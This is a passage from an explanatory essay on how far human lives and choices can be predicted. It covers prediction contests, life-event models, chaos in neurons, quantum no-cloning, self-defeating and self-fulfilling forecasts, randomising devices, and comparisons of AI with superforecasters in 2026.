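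A more capable AI could not have foreseen these events from the data up to age nine. It might have estimated the risk that Bella's father would die, but this would barely have changed its forecast. If the risk was 3 percent and his death would lower her grades by a full point, the best forecast would fall by only 0.03 points. The AI could do much better if it kept receiving information and updated its forecast after the death. A system that advised someone every day would work this way, so it would rarely have to forecast six years ahead.

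In other cases, the important facts already existed but nobody had recorded them. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enrol in a better school. Her average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. An AI interviewer like the one in Park and colleagues' study could have learned about the neighbour by talking to the family.

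It would be hard to know what to ask, though. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing facts that would have greatly improved the predictions. One boy had a landlord who built a basement gym to support his interest in fitness. Another had a wealthy family from another state as mentors. No questionnaire can have a question for every such person. An open-ended conversation might reveal them, but the AI would still have to judge how much a helpful landlord matters from few similar cases.

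The survey also recorded some facts too coarsely. At age nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The algorithm could not distinguish her from a child whose mother was merely distant. It predicted an average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25. An AI could avoid this by asking a follow-up question at the time.

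These problems all add to the irreducible error for the survey data. The algorithms may also have made poor use of the facts they had. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and assumed that only single variables and pairs of them matter, there would still be 500,500 effects to estimate from 2,121 families. Lundberg and colleagues saw no sign that anyone knows enough about how lives unfold to reduce that number much further.

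A superhuman AI might have enough information to predict whole lives, because it could draw on other studies and everything people have written about families. The 160 teams' similar results are only weak evidence against this, because all the teams worked from the same small sample.

### Records of millions of people

Denmark and the Netherlands keep registers that cover their whole populations over decades, so researchers there can train algorithms on far more people. The best-known attempt is life2vec, described in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023). The model treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It was trained on about a decade of Danish records on health, work, wealth and place of residence, and used to predict, among other things, who would die and how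 people would score on aspects of personality.

The researchers tested the predictions of death on a balanced sample, in which about as many people died as survived. This stops a model from scoring well by predicting that everyone will live, but accuracy on such a sample is a poor guide to accuracy in the general population. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 percent of those who will die and 80 percent of those who will survive. On a balanced sample it is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a group of 10,000 people of whom 100 will die, it would flag 80 of those 100 but also 1,980 people who will live, so only about 4 percent of its warnings would be correct. Predicting that everyone in this group will survive would be right 99 percent of the time.

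Death is also rarely a choice, so predicting it well is little evidence that a model can predict people's decisions. *LifeSentence* (2026) covers more of the events that people partly decide, such as changing jobs or finishing their education. It describes a language model trained on life histories from long-running surveys. The model receives a person's history up to a random point and predicts the next event and the person's age when it happens. It gets both right 35.3 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When it predicts the right event, its estimate of the age is off by 1.15 years on average.

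That is a large improvement on a hard task, since the model has to choose among many possible events and ages. But it predicts only one step ahead. If its errors were independent, it would get three events in a row right only about 4 percent of the time. It did worst on people in their twenties, when a lot tends to happen in a short time.

### Predicting who will have a child

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch contest that tested whether more data would help. In 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to the end of 2020. All of them could use a detailed survey. A smaller group could also use the national registers, which gave them data on about 4 million people, with records of income,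 jobs, education, housing and family going back to the mid-1990s.

The contest used a score called F1, which combines recall, the share of actual parents that the model finds, with precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| What the model uses | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts (such as age, sex, partner, education and existing children) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
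| The person's stated intention to have a child | not available | 0.64 |
| life2vec, adapted to the task | 0.57 | not tried |
| A language model fine-tuned on the records written out as text | 0.57 | not tried |
| Best entry (decision trees) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The best register model found 64 percent of the people who had a child, but only 55 percent of those it picked out had one. Since 15 percent of people in the registers had a child, these figures imply that the model was right about 87 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for always predicting "no child". Several teams tuned their models for F1, and tuning for accuracy instead might have made them slightly more accurate. The best survey model found 66 percent of the people who had a child, and 91 percent of those it picked out had one.

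The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, and the survey test covered only 395 people. But when Sivak and colleagues adjusted for the difference in birth rates, the survey model still scored 0.63. It also predicted better than the register model when they tested both on the same people.

#### More people, more facts or more text

The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's. Training it on more people raised the score, but there was little improvement beyond about 100,000 people. The register has millions of cases, so a shortage of examples is a much less likely explanation for the errors than it was in the Fragile Families Challenge. Different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21 percent of the people who had a child. Combining the models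 didn't improve the predictions.

People's stated plans were the most useful predictor. A model that used only their answers about whether and when they wanted a child scored 0.64, and just 38 percent of the survey entries beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed these answers from two of the strongest models, performance dropped substantially. Decades of official records could not replace them. An AI with all the register data would therefore still benefit from asking people about their plans, if they had any and were willing to share them.

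Adding new facts helped somewhat. When Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra input, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both survey and register data. Part of the gain came from the additional facts and part from patterns the register model had learned from its much larger sample.

Longer text about each person has not yet clearly improved predictions. The language model in the Dutch contest did no better than decision trees, but its text only restated what was already in the records. The text didn't include diaries, messages or interviews, and the organisers left out medical prescriptions and treatments because they were too sensitive. The contest ended in October 2024, so it didn't test newer language models. In the interviews that Park and colleagues used, most of the gain came from a small part of the transcript, but the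 predictions were about people's current attitudes. Researchers would need to give a current model long interviews and then wait several years to learn whether the same holds for life outcomes.

#### How much of the gap is chance?

Researchers can roughly estimate the ceiling for predicting births, because a good deal is known about the odds of conceiving. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which the predictor is given everyone's age, partnership status and intentions, and those intentions never change. Couples who want a child start trying at once. The only unknowns are how soon they conceive, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. The best possible F1 in this population was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

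The best real survey model scored 0.76, well below this. To close the gap without losing precision, it would have to identify 83 to 99 percent of the people who had a child, instead of 66 percent. Across all rounds of the contest, the best recall among high-precision entries rose by only 8 points.

The simulated ceiling could be too low, because genetic or medical data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as chance. Sivak and colleagues think it is more likely too high. Real couples separate, disagree, postpone and change their minds, and the simulation leaves this out. Some of the births the models missed probably depended on decisions the parents had not yet made in 2020.

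## Could chance or defiance defeat any predictor?

More data might have shown which way the undecided people in the Dutch contest were leaning, but other errors could remain no matter how much data and intelligence a predictor had. The brain may amplify chance events too small for anyone to measure, and someone who hears a forecast of her own choice can do the opposite or toss a coin.

### How fast small errors grow

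Heninger and Johnson build their case in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on how errors grow in a chaotic system. Suppose a predictor's measurement of the system is off by a small amount δ. The error grows on average like δe^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Once the error reaches some size Δ, the forecast is useless. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the predictor's horizon:

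T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of Δ/δ, better measurement extends it only slowly. Measuring a million times more precisely multiplies Δ/δ by a million but adds only ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 to the logarithm, so the horizon grows by 13.8/λ. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the growth of error as ignorance spreading leftwards through the digits of a written number. Each extra digit of precision extends the horizon by the same amount, however many digits the predictor already has.

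AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* applies this to a ball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Someone who knew the position to a tenth of a millimetre, about a million times less precisely, would lose track of the ball after three or four.

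The formula can be too pessimistic because λ is only an average. L. A. Smith and his colleagues showed that a positive λ doesn't by itself put a finite limit on how far ahead one can predict. Several common chaotic systems have regions where every error shrinks for a while, so a forecast that starts there stays accurate for longer.

It can also be too optimistic. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that the weather seems to have a fixed prediction horizon that better measurement cannot extend, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from the scale of individual storms to the largest weather patterns, four days to reach the storm scale from the next scale down, two days to reach that scale from the one below it, and so on. The total never exceeds 16 days, however small the error was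 at first. *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig) describes simulations that put the real horizon at about two weeks. Nobody knows whether brains have such a horizon.

### Chaos in neurons and in whole brains

Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) collects the biological evidence. Equations that describe the squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, rhythmic or chaotic activity, and experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour. One neuron in the spiny lobster works close to the boundary between rhythmic and chaotic activity and can cross it. In a group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about their activity doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

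Chaos also appears in the eye. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15 flashes a second, the response becomes chaotic, and people say the light is flickering. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal detects a smell it has learned.

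The formula shows how little better measurement would help in such cases.

| System | How fast the error grows | What a millionfold better measurement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | Fivefold per bounce | 8.6 bounces |
| Connected guinea-pig neurons | Doubles every 5–10 milliseconds | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
| Human brain during an epileptic seizure | Doubles every 0.3–0.5 seconds | 6–10 seconds |

The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is much weaker. Each scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Only recordings from seizures are clearly chaotic.

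Heninger and Johnson nevertheless conclude that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain, and that its activity can be inherently unpredictable in less than a second. That figure appears to come from the seizures, when people are not making considered decisions such as which job to take. It is also only the time an error takes to double, and a forecast can last longer than that. If the first measurement is off by a thousandth of the error the predictor can tolerate, the forecast fails after ten doublings, or 3 to 5 seconds.

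To make a person's choices inherently unpredictable, chaos would have to amplify chance events among atoms until they changed behaviour. This doesn't happen in a computer, because engineers design each bit to stay at 0 or 1 whatever its atoms are doing. The same program therefore gives the same result every time. If the brain has a similarly stable level between atoms and behaviour, chance events below that level will average out. Heninger and Johnson doubt that it does, but they admit that it is hard to show chaos linking every level from atoms to behaviour.

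They also argue that even a superintelligence could not track the atoms themselves. A being that could follow individual molecules could sort the fast ones from the slow ones and create a difference in temperature without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The usual answer in physics is that such a being can take its measurements but must release heat when it clears its memory. On that account, tracking every atom in a warm brain would be possible in principle but would take an enormous amount of energy, which may be just as effective a barrier in practice.

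Nervous systems can be stable where they need to be. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) gives the example of the 40,000 neurons that control the heart. After a transplant, these neurons usually never connect with the recipient's nervous system, yet the heart can keep beating properly for a decade or more.

### Predictable choices from unpredictable neurons

Behaviour can be much more stable than the cells that produce it. For example, in the flicker experiment, the retina's response is chaotic but what people say about the light is not.

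Suppose that 1,001 neurons, each on the edge of firing, vote by majority on whether a man orders tea or coffee. If each independently has a 55 percent chance of voting for tea, he will order tea about 99.9 percent of the time. If the chance is 50.5 percent, he will order it only about 62 percent of the time. Noise in the cells determines his order only when he is nearly indifferent. Real neurons influence one another, so their noise won't cancel as neatly, but chaos should still matter most when the choice is close.

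People's consistency with their own earlier answers gives a rough limit on how much chaos in the brain matters. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5 percent of their survey answers after two weeks, so any chaos in their brains changed at most about a fifth of them. That fifth also includes changes caused by mood, misreading, news and everything else that differed between the two surveys. This limit applies to survey answers over two weeks. Small accidents have far more time to add up over decades, when a missed train can lead to a different job and a different marriage.

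Even where chaos makes individual events unpredictable, their statistics may be easy to predict. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days, yet anyone can say that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but point out that in others the statistics also shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. They suspect that brains are often like this. But chaos might also help brains produce orderly statistics. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis by two neuroscientists, which suggests that brains may use chaos to calculate probabilities. In that case, a person's guess about where a sound came from might vary unpredictably from moment to moment, while the spread of her guesses stayed the same.

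Another reply is that a capable agent can avoid plans that depend on things it can't predict. Good pinball players, for example, keep the ball away from the disks. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* writes that only a fool gets into situations where he must perform like a genius. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that chaotic systems are common and planning requires prediction, so the argument from chaos would also imply that humans can't achieve very much. To show that a superintelligence couldn't outsmart us, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that exist.

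This reply refutes the claim that chaos would make a superintelligence harmless, but not the narrower claim, because avoiding the disks doesn't help anyone predict where the ball will go after it hits them. If someone wants to know what a woman torn between two options will decide next Tuesday, predicting something easier won't tell them.

### Copying a brain

A predictor that can't calculate what a brain will do might instead copy the brain and watch what the copy does. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks whether the laws of physics would allow this.

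The possible obstacle is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which states that no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If such copying were possible, one could measure many copies in different ways and work out the original state as precisely as one liked. But there is only one original, and measuring it generally disturbs it.

Whether this protects people from prediction depends on how small the details are that affect their choices. If choices depend only on how neurons are connected and how strongly, a sufficiently advanced scanner could record all of that without coming near the quantum limit. If choices also depend on much finer details, the scanner would change some of those details as it read them. Aaronson regards the level of detail that matters as an open question for neuroscience.

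He describes one way such details could matter. An electron in the brain absorbs a single particle of light, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near one of the channels that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons follow. Nobody knows whether this happens, or whether it would take seconds, hours or days to change what someone does. To defeat a predictor, the particle would also have to leave no traces except through its effect on the brain, because the predictor could learn about it from any others.

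Aaronson is mainly interested in whether human choices might be so unpredictable that nobody could know even their odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Radioactive decay is less unpredictable than that, because physicists can state the odds precisely even though nobody can say when a particular atom will decay. He thinks Knightian uncertainty in human choices would require brains to amplify tiny quantum details that have survived from the beginning of the universe without leaving any record a predictor could read. He says he is sceptical of this picture, and claims only that it is coherent and that experiments could refute it.

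The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty matters less for a predictor's accuracy than for free will. If a woman has a 60 percent chance of accepting a job, nobody can predict her answer with more than 60 percent confidence, even if the odds are perfectly knowable. A predictor with an imperfect copy of her brain could still estimate those odds, and see which choices were close, by running the copy 1,000 times with slightly different noise. It would also need to know what she was going to see and hear before she decided, because the copy would start to diverge from her as soon as their experiences differed.

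One commenter told Aaronson that brains will stay unpredictable for many ordinary reasons, so there is no need to invoke the no-cloning theorem. Aaronson answered that someone can always imagine a technology, such as tiny scanning robots, that removes a merely practical obstacle. He is right about what might eventually be possible, but practical obstacles will limit any predictor that people are likely to build soon long before quantum ones do.

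He also imagines a machine that correctly predicts what people will have for dinner, which films they will watch and which socks they will wear, but regularly gets their most important decisions wrong. Its overall accuracy would still be excellent, because people make far more everyday choices than important ones. Fund managers' largest holdings were harder to predict than their small ones, which is slight evidence for this pattern. But no one has measured whether life-changing decisions are generally closer calls than everyday ones.

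### Doing the opposite

Suppose a predictor tells a woman that she will take the train tomorrow, and she drives to work just to prove it wrong. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) asks whether someone could do this every time, even if the predictor knew all the laws of nature and the complete initial state of the universe. Most people would say that nothing could stop her.

Defying a prediction doesn't require free will, or even a brain. A lamp with a simple sensor could switch on whenever someone showed it a card reading "off", and switch off whenever the card read "on". The lamp isn't random, and anyone who sees the card can predict what the lamp will do, but no prediction shown to the lamp on a card can be correct.

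The obvious way around this is to keep the prediction secret. The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), argued that even secrecy might not be enough. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A predictor has all the relevant facts and laws and enough computing power to work out what a certain person will do.
2. That person wants above all to avoid being predictable. She has the same facts and laws, and enough computing power to work out what the predictor will predict.
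3. She works out the prediction and does something else.
4. So the predictor gets it wrong, although it lacked nothing it needed.

As Lewis and Richardson note, this unpredictability would not depend on any randomness in physics or any gap in the predictor's knowledge.

The trouble is that how much calculation is "enough" for each side depends on how much the other side does, as Lewis and Richardson pointed out in their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. Suppose the woman performs A steps of calculation before she acts, and the predictor performs P steps. To predict her by simulating her, the predictor has to go through all her steps and a few more, so P must be greater than A. To reproduce the prediction and then do the opposite, she has to go through all the predictor's steps and a few more, so A must be greater than P, which contradicts the first requirement.

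Scriven's argument requires the woman and the predictor to both do enough calculation to succeed, which is impossible. Whatever fixed amount one of them does, some amount is enough for the other to succeed. If the predictor has more computing power, it can finish its prediction while she is still working out what it will predict. If she has more, she can avoid being predicted, but then the predictor lacked the computing power it needed.

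Aaronson notes that one agent needs only slightly more computing power than another to predict it. He cites a result from computer science that a program allowed n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the size of the input. An unaided person trying to defy a superhuman machine's predictions would lose, but she would have a better chance with a comparable machine of her own.

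The lamp's future follows entirely from the card and the wiring, and the only impossible thing is to write that future on the card. This suggests that Takács, following an argument Karl Popper published in 1950, is wrong to conclude from the puzzle that an omniscient predictor is logically impossible and that determinism therefore contradicts itself. But a predictor does have to account for the effects of its own announcements. A system that talks to someone every day has to predict how she will respond to each thing it might say.

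A predictor can also prove that it was right without giving her the chance to defy it. Aaronson suggests putting the prediction in a sealed envelope that she opens after she has chosen. The digital version is a cryptographic commitment. The predictor publishes a scrambled prediction beforehand and releases the key later, so anyone can check that it didn't change its answer.

Nobody can follow advice they haven't seen, and acting on a secret prediction may reveal it. If a wine merchant predicts that a contrary customer will buy Rioja and puts a case of it by the door, the customer can infer the prediction from the display and buy something else.

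### Forecasts that change what a crowd does

Published forecasts about groups can also change what people do. A poll may encourage voters to back the leading candidate or the losing one. Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can still be right, even if each correction sets off another reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with social and economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with elections.

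Suppose a museum publishes a forecast of the share of its members who will come on Saturday. The members dislike crowds, so if the forecast is p, the share that actually comes is 0.7 − 0.4p.

| Published forecast | Members who come |
|---|---|
| 70% | 42% |
| 42% | 53.2% |
| 53.2% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 50% |

A forecast of 70 percent puts so many people off that only 42 percent come. If the museum had published 42 percent instead, more than that would have come. The forecast that comes true is the one that already allows for its own effect:

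0.7 − 0.4p = p, so 0.7 = 1.4p and p = 0.5

Such a number, called a fixed point, exists for any continuous response, meaning one in which a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what people do. Let f(p) be the share of people who come when the forecast is p. This share can't be below 0 or above 1, so the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. The difference changes without jumps as p moves from 0 to 1, so it must equal zero at some p, where the forecast is exactly right. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer gives the same result for forecasts that contain several numbers, such as the shares of several parties.

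A single all-or-nothing contrarian has no fixed point. Suppose he goes to the museum whenever the published chance of his going is below 50 percent and stays home otherwise. He is certain to go if the forecast is 30 percent and certain to stay home if it is 50 or 80 percent. Because his true chance of going jumps from 100 percent to 0 with nothing in between, no published number can equal it. A plain "he will" or "he won't" also fails.

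The turnout of a crowd of such people is predictable, even though each person's choice is not. Suppose 1,000 contrarians each go only if the forecast turnout is below a personal limit, and their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If the forecast is p, about 1 − p of them will go, so a forecast of 50 percent will be correct to within about one person. The museum can publish an accurate turnout forecast, but it still can't correctly tell any member in advance what he will do after hearing his own forecast.

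A correct forecast may exist without anyone knowing how to find it. The museum needs to know how its members respond to forecasts, which it can learn only by publishing some. In this case it could find the correct forecast by trial and error, because each week's turnout is closer to 50 percent than the last. If members reacted more strongly to the forecasts, each correction could overshoot by more than the one before.

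There may also be more than one forecast that would come true if published. If a newspaper predicts that 2 percent of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week, perhaps 2 percent will, but if it predicts 90 percent, the resulting panic might well make that true too. A forecaster who decides which of these to publish is choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

### Choosing at random

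Someone who can't outthink a predictor may still be able to defeat it by not thinking at all. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One of them, the predictor, wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the second player chooses heads exactly half the time, at random, in a way that is unrelated to anything the predictor knows. If the predictor guesses heads with probability g, its chance of being right is

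g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × 0.5 = 0.5

The answer is the same whatever g is, so the predictor's intelligence makes no difference. Nor does it help against a continuous version of the contrarian, who goes to the museum with probability 1 − p when the published chance is p. The only forecast that matches his actual probability is 50 percent, which is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about whether he will go.

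People find it very hard to play this way. When they try to be random, they tend to switch too often, because a long run of the same choice doesn't look random to them. A hundred tosses of a fair coin have about an 80 percent chance of including a run of at least six heads or six tails, but few people making up a sequence would include one. If a player chooses heads and tails equally often but switches 60 percent of the time, a predictor can be right 60 percent of the time by always guessing that the player will switch.

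Two engineers at Bell Labs built machines to exploit such habits in the 1950s. David Hagelbarger's machine, which he described in *SEER, A Sequence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against human opponents, or 53.3 percent. A machine facing random players would have less than a one in ten billion chance of doing that well, so it had found a pattern, though it still lost almost half the plays.

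Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memorandum, *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine*. It sorted the game into eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether he had switched his choice between them. For each situation, it stored whether the player had switched or stayed the last two times it arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. When the engineers set the two machines against each other, Shannon's won about 55 plays for every 45 it lost, despite its smaller memory.

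A player who knows Shannon's rule can use it to beat the machine. In each situation, he makes the same move twice and then changes. The machine predicts a third repeat, so he is certain to win when he changes. The next time that situation comes up, his last two moves there differ, so the machine guesses at random. He repeats his latest move, which wins half the time and makes the machine predict another repeat. Overall he wins 75 percent of plays, although keeping track of eight situations in his head is not easy. Anyone who can work out a predictor's fixed rule and keep up with it can exploit it in the same way.

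Aaronson got a higher score with a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. To predict the next press, the program checked which key had more often followed the same sequence of recent presses. It was regularly right about 70 percent of the time. This isn't precisely comparable with Hagelbarger's 53.3 percent, because Aaronson's report is informal and doesn't give the number of players. Hagelbarger's players were also trying to win a game rather than pressing keys freely.

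Aaronson compares his result with a well-known brain-scanning experiment. Soon and colleagues used scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, four or more seconds in advance, with about 60 percent accuracy. A few lines of code did better without a scanner, but on a different task. Soon and colleagues left long gaps between presses to stop one choice from influencing the next, and the runs of repeated presses looked much as they would if the choices had been independent. Aaronson proposes testing the scans against a program that uses only a person's earlier presses. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of the 60 percent accuracy came from the brain scans.

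#### Using a coin

People can't choose randomly in their heads, but they can use a coin. If someone assigns one option to heads and the other to tails, and then obeys the toss, no predictor can average better than 50 percent accuracy. With six options and a fair die, the limit is about 17 percent.

The limit holds only if the predictor can't predict the device. A camera that tracked a coin in the air might work out how it would land. The "random" numbers on a phone often come from a program, and someone who knew the program and its starting value could calculate them all. Aaronson describes a more secure method that relies on quantum mechanics. It uses a few random bits to choose measurements on separated particles, and the results supply many more random bits. If the results pass certain statistical tests, they can't have existed before the measurements, unless signals can travel faster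 than light or the particles were somehow correlated in advance with the choice of measurements. As far as anyone knows, a predictor of any intelligence would do no better than chance on these numbers.

Randomness works best when being predictable is itself the danger. A building is harder to rob if its guard patrols at random times, and a tax inspector is harder to cheat if he picks returns at random. For most choices, the privacy gained would mean accepting worse results. If a diner would enjoy the fish twice as much as the steak, tossing a coin reduces his enjoyment by a quarter on average. Tossing a coin also hides only the choice left to chance. A predictor can't tell which dish he will order, but it may well predict that he will be at that restaurant on Friday, choosing between those two dishes.

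He also has to accept the coin's result. If he wants fish and tosses once more when the first toss comes up steak, the chance of fish rises to 75 percent, and anyone who knows he wants fish can predict his choice with that accuracy.

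## How much room is left above the best human forecasters?

Tossing a coin can make one diner's choice unpredictable, but it hardly changes how many portions of fish a restaurant sells in a year. Elections, wars, sales and hit songs are harder to predict than this example suggests, because voters and customers copy one another and a few leaders can start a war. But experts have competed for years to forecast such events, so there is a better record of how machines compare with people at forecasting them than at predicting individual choices.

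### AI against expert forecasters in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of a system's overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half comes from "market" questions, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events.

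In October 2025 the best AI system had a Brier score of 0.102, which was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year. That seems to have happened slightly early. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions.

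The evidence for the human score in this comparison is thin. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems now answer, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the contest's data, the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. If 20 systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, about ten would finish ahead. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

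In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting website Metaculus gave the same 99 questions at the same time to ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots (automated forecasters built on language models). The bot team scored −1.25, where zero would be a tie, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

These scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities that each side gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 70 percent to the correct answer of a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −1.25 means about 69 percent. So the bots closed nearly all of the gap in a year, but individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

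An AI won the summer Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also notes that the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that its questions cover only four months. The Cup has about fifty questions, so luck also matters a good deal. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, even a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such wins to exhibition results.

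The best AI systems are therefore about level with the best human forecasters on short-range questions, and nobody has shown they are clearly ahead. Less is known about other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The top human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

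#### Leaked answers and borrowed forecasts

A language model can seem to predict an event that its training data already cover. If the data run to December, they may include the result of a November election, and telling the model to ignore that result doesn't reliably fix the problem. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid it by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

A bot can also score well by copying other people's forecasts, so Metaculus hid the professionals' predictions from the bots. On ForecastBench, entrants can receive the current market price along with a market question, and repeating that price is a good forecast. *The copier line* found that, as of 11 August 2026, no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given. Matching superforecasters on those questions is still an achievement, but it doesn't show that the systems have information the market price doesn't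 already reflect.

### Picking winners on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well AI could predict the choices of a crowd of customers. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays to have new products made. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended. About 20 language models read an anonymous summary of each project and judged, for every possible pair, which would raise more. A group of 346 managers also read summaries and compared three pairs each, while three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects. The researchers published the predictions before the results were known.

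| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is too large to plausibly be chance, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also picked as the best of about 20 models after the results came in, so its score probably includes some luck. In a second test, on 26 other projects and without human forecasters, it was again among the strongest models, though the correlations were lower.

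The combined managers did much better at spotting the biggest successes than their correlation suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's picks. But one project raised over a third of all the money, so this measure depends heavily on whether a forecaster happened to pick it.

When Csaszar and colleagues combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar calls this an "augmentation trap". "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases", Csaszar told the University of Michigan's news service (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*).

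That is too general a conclusion. If two forecasts have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other, the correlation of their equally weighted average with the outcome is roughly

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂))

With 0.74 and 0.45, this formula gives the reported 0.67 if the two rankings correlated at 0.58, the highest agreement the researchers found between an investor and a top model. If they had correlated at only 0.2, the average would have reached about 0.77 and beaten the model alone. A less accurate person can still improve an AI's forecast by adding information the forecast doesn't already reflect. This investor had read the same summaries the model was given, and the investor's ranking seems to have reflected much the same information, but less reliably.

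Adding weaker bots can also make a combined forecast less accurate. In the Metaculus tournament, teams of two to ten top bots did slightly better than the best bot alone, but accuracy fell as teams grew to include weaker bots.

### The case for a low ceiling

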